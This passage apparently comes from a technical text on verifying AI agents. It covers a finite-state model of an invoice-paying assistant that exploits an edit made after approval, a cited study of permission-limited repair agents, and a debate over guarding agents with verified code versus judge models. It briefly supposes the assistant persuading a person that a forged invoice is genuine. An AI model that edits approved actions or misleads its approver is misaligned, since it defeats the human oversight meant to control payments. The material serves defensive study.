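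A finite-state model can do this by letting the network choose any action at any time. For example, an imaginary assistant that pays invoices can propose a payment, edit the proposal and ask the code to pay. A person can approve a proposal, which sets a flag, and the code pays only if the flag is set. The requirement is that the code never pays anything the person has not approved. The model does not need to include the amounts, only whether the current proposal is the one the person approved.

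A search finds a four-move violation in which the assistant proposes a payment, the person approves it, the assistant edits it, and the code pays. As in the flag program, something changes between the test and the action that relies on it. If every edit clears the flag, the requirement holds whatever the language model does. This result still assumes that the real code matches the finite-state model and that the assistant has no other way to pay.

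In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) proved a similar result about permissions. The task was to repair small programs made of AND, OR and XOR gates arranged in a tree. All the gates started as AND. An agent proposed changes, the surrounding code rejected changes to gates the agent was not allowed to edit, and a checker compared each program with the full table of correct outputs.

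Suppose a program has four inputs. One gate reads inputs 1 and 2, another reads inputs 3 and 4, and a final AND gate combines their results. The agent may set each of the first two gates to AND, OR or XOR, but it may not edit the final gate. The target is "inputs 1 and 2 are both true, or inputs 3 and 4 are both true". When only inputs 1 and 2 are true, the target is true. The gate for inputs 3 and 4 gives false, because AND, OR and XOR all give false when both their inputs are false. The final AND gate therefore gives false, so no agent can solve this task under these permissions.

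Lu also compared two ways of searching for a repair in 36,864 paired runs. One tried candidates in a fixed order, and the other used the same order but skipped candidates that contradicted an earlier error report. With eight inputs and every gate editable, there were 2,187 possible targets. The first method needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker, and the second needed 10.42. Both eventually solved every target, so skipping candidates made the search faster but did not make any new solutions available.

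These agents were simple search procedures, and the study used no neural network. The proof about permissions does not depend on what proposes the changes, so it would also cover a language model that proposed changes through the same code. The search measurements do not carry over to language models. The checker also had a complete table of correct answers, which most tasks for language models lack, though some have an equivalent. For example, when an AI agent proved the lemmas in the Iris library, automatic checks decided whether each proof was valid, so nobody had to trust the network's reasoning.

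### Is it enough to verify the surroundings?

One view is that verifying the surrounding program gives most of the guarantees people need. An agent can delete a file or send money only through code, and that code can block the action. The guarantee also holds if the network is replaced, whereas the proof about the car has to be repeated after retraining. NASA used a similar idea when it put a limiter around the F-15's learning network, although it tested the limiter instead of proving it correct. Daggitt and colleagues likewise recommend designing systems so that the safety-critical properties are provable, leaving the network free to serve other goals.

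The opposing view is that the most important behavior remains inside the network. The repaired payment assistant can still describe a forged invoice as genuine and persuade the person to approve it. Narrower permissions would help, but they make an agent less useful. A programming agent that may run any command has few forbidden actions for a proof to rule out. A proof that assumes nothing about the network can show that the assistant never pays without approval, but not that it ever pays a genuine invoice, because the network might never propose the payment.

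Both views are right about different requirements. Verifying the code around the network works well when that code can detect what it must prevent, such as a payment without approval. It does not work for preventing misleading summaries, because ordinary code cannot detect them.

Developers can ask another language model to judge the summary, but the guarantee then depends on a network again. A majority vote helps only under strict conditions. Lu shows that if each judgement is right at least two-thirds of the time and all the judgements are independent, the majority of 101 votes has a less than 0.4% chance of being wrong. Repeated calls to the same model are unlikely to be independent, since a model that accepts a forgery once will probably accept it again.
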